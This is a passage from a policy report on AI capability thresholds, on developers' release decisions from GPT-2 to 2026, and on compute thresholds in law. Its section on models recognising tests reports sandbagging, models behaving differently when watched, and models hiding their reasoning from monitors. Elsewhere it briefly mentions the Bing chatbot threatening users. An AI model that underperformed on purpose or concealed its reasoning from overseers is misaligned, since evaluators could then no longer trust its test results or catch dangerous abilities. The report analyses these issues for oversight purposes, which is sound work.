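where G is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, b is the share of them that get past the safeguards, p₁ is a group's chance of success with the model's help and p₀ is its chance without it. Suppose that 50 groups make an attempt each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success on its own, and that a regulator tolerates an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If the model has no safeguards, b is 1 and p₁ can be at most 3 in 100,000. The model may triple a group's chance of success. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, b is 0.1 and the model may increase the chance 21-fold.

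These invented numbers illustrate the strength of risk thresholds, which account for safeguards and for how many people want to do harm, and which let a regulator compare AI with other dangers. A capability threshold leaves these factors out or relies on unstated assumptions about them.

This threshold is hard to apply in practice because it depends on how many groups make an attempt, and nobody knows that number to within a factor of ten. If 500 groups make an attempt instead of 50, the threshold allows a model without safeguards to raise the chance of success by only a fifth. No trial could measure the chances of success either, because even with 100,000 volunteers, the expected result would be one success without the model and three with it.

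Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable, and that risk thresholds should play a larger part if risk estimates become more reliable.

Current policies contain parts of this approach. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds for biology and cyberattack referred to additional expected harm on a severe scale, but also gave no figure. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report why it believes that a model's benefits justify its risks. Without a stated probability, a reader can't tell whether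 two companies that both call a risk acceptable mean the same thing.

### Weak elicitation

Testers can conclude that a model lacks an ability when they have only failed to bring it out. Anthropic found this problem in its own tests when it reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024. It reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or best-of-N, in which testers take several answers and keep the best. Best-of-N matters because an attacker who can recognise a successful answer can keep trying until the model gives one.

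Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had substantially understated its models' abilities, and it began to track gaps between test results and those abilities. Its 2024 policy also required testers to match the effort they would expect from likely attackers. That standard is sensible but hard to meet when the attackers have a lot of time and money. AISI's hacking exercises show how much a test with a low token limit can miss, because models solved some of them only when allowed tens of millions of tokens. According to METR, only seven of the company policies it compared address how to elicit a model's full abilities.

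Developers can reduce the danger by leaving a safety buffer below the threshold and repeating the tests on hosted models as better techniques appear, but neither gives an exact margin.

### Tests that models already pass

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. It then loses its main use, showing that a model is not dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but warned that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not rest on those assessments alone.

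Biology has the same problem. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2's predecessor, points out that the decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that MCNAIR could identify was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8.

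Trials with people are more realistic, but they are slow and usually so small that they can't rule out a real chance of success even if every attempt fails.

A company whose tests are saturated can treat the model as though it had reached the threshold. This avoids the worst mistake, treating a dangerous model as safe, and doesn't require a new test, so it is a reasonable default for hosted models. It becomes a problem if later models can't be shown to be harmless either, because the restrictions then apply indefinitely and are the same for a slightly dangerous model as for a very dangerous one. Companies still need harder tests to tell such models apart.

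### Models that recognise tests

Models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model sometimes remarked on being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

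A model's ability to recognise tests affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. A model that recognises a hacking exercise can still solve it, and its score will understate its ability only if it deliberately holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as an area for further research, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks.

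Testers can check whether a model is deliberately underperforming by making tests more like real use, studying the model's internal activity, or training a copy directly on the task so that it has less opportunity to hold back. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test or intends to fail, but this check is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. It adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

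Because models may hide dangerous abilities, a low score from a very capable model deserves less trust than the same score from a weak one. A high score remains informative, since a model cannot fake a solution to a hard problem when a program checks the answer. This does not mean that models usually hide dangerous abilities, and rising scores on most tests suggest that they do not do so across the board.

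### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. One of its thresholds covered models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" for further study, explaining that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, no longer seemed to require stronger safeguards.

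In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a higher biology threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons, and the current version requires a model to be able to replace a scarce specialist. Weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach the threshold. That finding would have nearly met the threshold as worded in 2025.

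Anthropic says the new wording follows the danger more closely, which is plausible because a model can speed up experts' work without making a new kind of attack possible. The company also publishes each version of the policy with a record of changes, and its board must approve those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In July 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. Constant or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November it declared that it had met the narrower threshold, which suggests that it had not made the revision only to escape its commitments.

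The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. Williams and Freund write that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. In 2025 Anthropic could still deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready. The 2026 policy makes the firmest commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

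That argument may be right, but it weakens the case for thresholds as promises made in advance, because such promises should withstand competitive pressure. Anthropic itself says that the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. A public body could also fix the wording of a threshold before it knew which company would reach it first.

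### Abilities and actual harm

The same ability can be dangerous in one setting and nearly harmless in another. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards and different users. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The target's defences matter too. A software company that repairs a flaw within hours has less to fear from a model that finds flaws.

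This objection would defeat a rule that banned every model above a threshold, but the three companies' policies use the threshold to decide when safeguards must be good enough. The companies consider users and defences when they assess those safeguards. OpenAI, for example, estimates the likelihood of severe harm in actual use, with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems explicitly depends on how a model is used, since it applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

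A developer that assesses a model's abilities separately from its safeguards knows how bad a safeguard failure could be. A safeguard can fail suddenly if someone finds a way around it, and thieves who steal the weights can remove it, but the model's abilities remain. The distinction largely disappears for models with open weights, because users can remove their safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named, measurable threats. A threat must also be plausible, severe and new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, for instance, and deals with it through other rules. These conditions keep a company from spending effort on remote or minor dangers. But a threshold gives no protection against a danger that nobody has described, and a model could do harm through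 an ability its developer has no test for.

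## Release decisions from GPT-2 to 2026

AI developers began holding back models years before any of them wrote down a capability threshold, and even in 2026 one of the strictest restrictions was not based on the developer's published thresholds. The companies' own documents show fairly well what they tested and restricted, but give less information about what they had expected from scaling. In several cases, those expectations seem to have played no part in the decision.

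### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the company's first GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

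OpenAI withheld GPT-2 eleven months before Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws appeared, so it had no published formula to go by. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without special training, and OpenAI supposed that more compute and data would improve these skills in later models. But it withheld GPT-2 because of what the model could already write. On well-covered topics such as Brexit, about half of its passages were reasonable, and OpenAI could imagine people using it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI had not measured whether GPT-2 would make any of these easier. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

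OpenAI decided on a staged release only in May, as MIT Technology Review notes, and then published a larger version about every three months.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Its own staff's impression of the samples |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
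| November | 1.5 billion | The largest version was only slightly more convincing than the previous one |

Between release stages, OpenAI gave outside researchers the larger versions to study. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the better samples as the model wrote. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, yet it published the 774-million-parameter version at the same time. Other developers' capabilities probably influenced the decision more, as Nvidia had already trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

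OpenAI's reasoning in November came closest to an argument from scale. Readers had rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The first rough doubling of parameters had added 0.65 points and the second about 0.2. OpenAI said that the small second increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version.

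That was a sound reason to release this model, because the comparison involved no extrapolation. It would have been a poor forecast for larger models. In a different experiment, described in OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, readers had to tell machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 62% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters but only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, for the one with 175 billion.

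OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 without a reliable way to detect its text, partly so that other people could work on the problem. In August, OpenAI had thought that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but in November its own detector was only about 95% accurate. If one article in a hundred were synthetic, and a detector caught 95% of those but also wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, only about 16% of the articles it flagged would be synthetic.

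Other developers had published larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Solaiman records that the release caused debate and that staged release was later recommended. OpenAI did not use staged release again for GPT-3, which it offered only as a hosted service.

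### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It had forecast the model's loss very closely, so it knew early on roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text. If a scaling law influenced any release decision of that period, this is the most likely case, but OpenAI's published account does not connect the forecast to the release. OpenAI attributed the seven months between training and release to the need to test the model and make it safer.

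More than 50 outside experts in cybersecurity, biological risk and other fields tried to get harmful outputs from GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It could not, although the testers had an earlier version and did not fine-tune it for the task. OpenAI then used examples of bad answers in further training. In OpenAI's own tests, the released model complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

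OpenAI worried that the launch might push other companies to race, so it also asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity would affect this risk. They expected that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each slow the race. OpenAI still released the model in March.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, paying ChatGPT subscribers got access immediately and developers could join a waiting list. OpenAI at first limited image input to one partner, and it never published the weights. It also kept the model's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety.

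The delay was shorter in practice than these dates suggest. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which it had opened to testers five weeks earlier, ran on GPT-4. The chatbot had insulted and threatened some users in long conversations, and Microsoft had responded by limiting their length. Months of expert testing had not prevented this behavior, perhaps because Microsoft had its own version of the model and its own safeguards.

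### Anthropic's reluctance to lead

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI, and the company expected larger models to become much more capable. Anthropic disclosed in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up progress elsewhere by demonstrating what a frontier model could do. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

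In this case, Anthropic compared Claude with competitors' models and did not claim that Claude was dangerous. The founders worried about a race because they believed in scaling, but they did not base the timing of the release on a forecast of Claude's abilities.

People later disagreed about whether Anthropic had promised to keep doing this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the impression from Dario Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on common benchmarks. When asked, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

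The first Claude is good evidence that Anthropic held back in practice in 2022. The evidence for a commitment is much weaker, because it rests on people's memories of conversations, and no public document contained such a promise. The word "meaningfully" is also vague. A company could release several models, each slightly better than the best public one, and say that no single launch broke the promise, even if together they moved the frontier a long way.

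The Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 followed a different principle, under which Anthropic would judge a model by the harm it could do. A safe model could go out however far ahead it was, and a competitor's dangerous model would not have excused a dangerous one from Anthropic. (The 2026 version does give weight to what competitors do.)

The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 is a rare case in which a quantity derived from scaling laws had a formal role. The model solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal test of coding agents, while Claude 3 Opus had solved 38%. Anthropic nevertheless said that the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that required the full set of safety tests. It ran some tests anyway, and AISI examined a near-final version. The compute threshold would therefore have allowed less testing of a model that had improved a great deal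 at work relevant to autonomous AI. That October, Anthropic kept the factor of four but applied it to results on automated tests in risky fields.

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's first High rating

In 2025, within two months of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to treat a model as dangerous in biology without being sure that it was.

Anthropic had forecast this when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, writing that its next model would quite probably need stronger safeguards. It based the forecast on recent biology and chemistry test scores, which had been rising from one model to the next, and not on training compute.

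In one test of Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and that multiplying them by 5 would add significant risk.

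Opus 4 passed on those numbers alone, but the groups were small and each average had an uncertainty of 13 points, so at the extremes the factor could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for earlier models, and in May 2025 it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a step that IntuitionLabs also records. Classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, but customers could still use the model for nearly everything else. New security measures also made the weights harder to steal.

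Almost a year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a much stronger model still said it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed this threshold, and the company kept the safeguards on. Developers can tolerate this kind of uncertainty for a long time if the safeguards are narrow.

OpenAI reached the same position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first product the company treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February, it had described its models as close to this level and, based on the trend, expected them to cross it soon. By July, it had prepared programs to screen conversations about biology and procedures for banning accounts. It released ChatGPT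 agent to paying customers with these in place, and treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August.

The forecast affected how early both companies built the safeguards. The final decisions depended on tests of the finished models and on how much doubt the companies would tolerate. Neither company justified the rating by the amount of training compute.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

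Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. The review was to check whether the model might damage Anthropic's internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic describes the signs it saw in training only as "early indications", so they could have come from the loss, benchmark scores or something else.

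Anthropic also compared the finished model with a trend over time. It calculated capability scores using Ho and colleagues' method, but with many benchmarks of its own, and included only those of its models that had set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

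Mythos Preview was better than the older trend predicted. Anthropic traced the improvement to particular advances by its human researchers, which a scaling law fitted to the company's older methods could not have included. Anthropic made the comparison to find out whether AI was speeding up its research, and did not give the result as a reason for restricting the model.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The model solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic gave it from Cybench on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. A third test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts,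 while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two bugs, but it remained well ahead of the older models without them. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because it left out the protective layer that isolates the browser from the rest of the computer.

Anthropic gave more weight to the model's work on real software. With little human guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote programs to exploit them. In independent tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. AISI called this a step up in a field already improving fast.

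Biological risk played little part in the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Every plan for a catastrophic attack that trial participants produced with the model had critical shortcomings, and Anthropic thought that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, because it had no threshold for cyberattack.

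The first users came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that could use the model for defensive security. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The terms allowed only security work. Anthropic monitored the partners' hacking requests for misuse but did not block them, because the release was so limited and Anthropic wanted trusted defenders to have full use of the model. Its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons still applied.

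Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same abilities before long, and wanted the owners of important software to find its flaws first. This argument rests on a forecast about competitors, but Anthropic gave no date or calculation for it.

Over the next six weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws then became slower than finding them. Anthropic later offered access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

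### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had moved from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it had built safeguards it was prepared to rely on, not because the model itself was less dangerous. Fable 5 was more capable than anything the company had released before. After people inside and outside Anthropic tried to get around the safeguards against hacking, the company judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

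Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, went to a small group of vetted partners. The US government interrupted the release of both versions for some weeks that summer.

The safeguards for biology were at first much too broad by Anthropic's own later standard. When they detected a biology question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%.

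Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. Mythos costs the same as Fable. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

Anthropic has published scores that help show what the restriction applies to. The table compares two Mythos models with Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that was tested with its safeguards off.

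| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on all three. Yet Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 widely with its safeguards on, and security teams have to apply for its full hacking abilities, as they do for Mythos. Anthropic is therefore restricting particular uses of several models and deciding who may have the safeguards loosened, rather than reserving its most capable models for selected customers. Outside the risky fields, the difference in performance can be tiny. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

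Anthropic explains the two versions in terms of what the model can do in cybersecurity and biology and how well the safeguards work, without mentioning training compute or predicted loss. Mowshowitz says that in assessing models for such releases, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the scores go up, and the company then judges whether the new model has crossed a line. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, though he disagreed with the one on automated AI research.

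### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safeguards of this kind stop working once a model's weights are published. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. It opened a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later.

That month, The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" that the model's score on a hacking test had fallen from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the version that anyone can now download still has about five-sixths of the original improvement over that model.

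A user who can try again may hardly notice the difference. If attempts were independent, a model with an 81% success rate would succeed at least once in two attempts 96% of the time. The true figure is lower because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same hard tasks. Removing the material may also help most on the hardest tasks, but a fall of nine and a half points in a single score is not enough to establish that.

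There is better evidence for this method in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, and their other abilities barely declined. Hacking ability is probably harder to remove. A dangerous biological procedure depends on specific facts that a model may not be able to work out, whereas finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, which a developer can't remove if it wants to sell a good programming model. Fortune reported that Anthropic also attributed Mythos Preview's security abilities to its general coding and reasoning skills.

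OpenAI had taken a different approach with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. The copy did not reach OpenAI's High capability level, and the company released the model. Such a test gives a much better estimate of the worst case than testing only the published model, although someone with newer methods could still make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

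Moonshot had to decide what to leave out of training before it could know how the finished model would perform, so in that sense it acted on an expectation. But the reported aim was to limit misuse, and the reports do not mention a scaling law or predicted score.

### What moved the decisions

| Case | What moved the decision | Part played by scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Neither a forecast nor a formal test: staff impressions and fear of misuse | A general expectation about later models |
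| GPT-2, later stages | Test results and replication by others | A comparison of credibility across model sizes |
| First Claude, 2022 | Neither: Claude's lead over public models | A general belief that scale brings ability |
| GPT-4 | Test results and work on safeguards | An accurate forecast of loss, with no stated effect on release |
| Claude Opus 4 | Test results that could not rule out danger | None stated |
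| ChatGPT agent | Test results and precaution | None stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test results in hacking | None stated for the restriction |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Test results for the model and its safeguards | None stated |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Neither: a general aim of limiting misuse | None stated |

No developer in these cases restricted a model because a scaling law predicted it would be dangerous. OpenAI kept GPT-2, which people often remember as a warning about scale, private because of text its staff had seen the model produce. The forecasts that mattered in 2025 extrapolated test results from earlier models to the next one, and companies used them to prepare safeguards.

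The developers could test these models because the models already existed. Forecasts may have mattered more to decisions not to train a model, or to train it behind stronger security, but companies rarely publish such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have used undisclosed internal predictions, since both treat the details of their scaling research as commercial secrets. The public record therefore shows that the companies did not justify these restrictions by scaling laws, but it cannot rule out that forecasts influenced them internally.

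## Compute thresholds in law

Developers have rarely cited training compute to justify a release decision, but lawmakers have repeatedly used it to decide which models a law covers. A law has to apply to companies whose test results the government has not seen, and often to unfinished models. Training compute is one of the few things about such a model that its developer can quantify in advance. The table shows the main rules and their status in December 2026.

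| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Power to stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report on security and test results | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights | 10^26 operations | Get a licence to send unpublished weights to many countries | None over hosted services or published weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
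| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes: the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | None directly | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, plus registration | None on safety grounds | Takes effect in January 2027 |

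### The American federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not require companies to run tests or adopt security measures. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to push companies to do both, because no company would want to look irresponsible.

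The executive order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP may never have applied to a finished model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later.

In its last days, the Biden administration also set a threshold of 10^26 operations in an export control, part of its AI Diffusion Framework. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with more computation than that to many countries. This could have blocked a transfer, but not either of the usual forms of release, because customers abroad could still have used a model on American servers and the rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would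 withdraw the rule.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider, usually the developer, must evaluate the model, try to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

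The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the Commission will normally treat a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability such a model should have. It preferred compute because compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that a provider can easily estimate. It also called compute "an imperfect proxy" and said it might use benchmarks in future.

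A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that a model will cross it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the deadline can fall before training ends. The provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but must prove it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

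The Act counts cumulative compute, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Providers can estimate it from the hardware they used or from the model's design, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines allow an error of 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be acceptable even if the provider had used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

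These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to run its own tests, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would do little about a model whose weights are already public. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so this is not a licensing system. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it will first try to settle problems in "technical compliance dialogues".

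The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes. Heim and Koessler think the figure should also move as the most advanced models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In May, a wider amendment of the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP.

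### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and would have forbidden developers to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have set a threshold close to one based on effective compute, which is difficult to measure. Legislators dropped the clause, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote in his veto message that a key question was whether a law should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks.

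SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but not the ban. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost its ban. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which closely follow California's law.

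The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan that describes their capability thresholds and what they do when a model reaches them. With every new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York requires a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

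A large developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The law can therefore discourage a release indirectly, because a company whose plan says it will withhold a model above a certain capability threshold would break the law by releasing that model. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

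New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. Neither condition depends on how dangerous the model is.

Both state laws could still be amended or overturned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The federal government has since sought early access to leading models through a voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order.

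### Compute as a first filter

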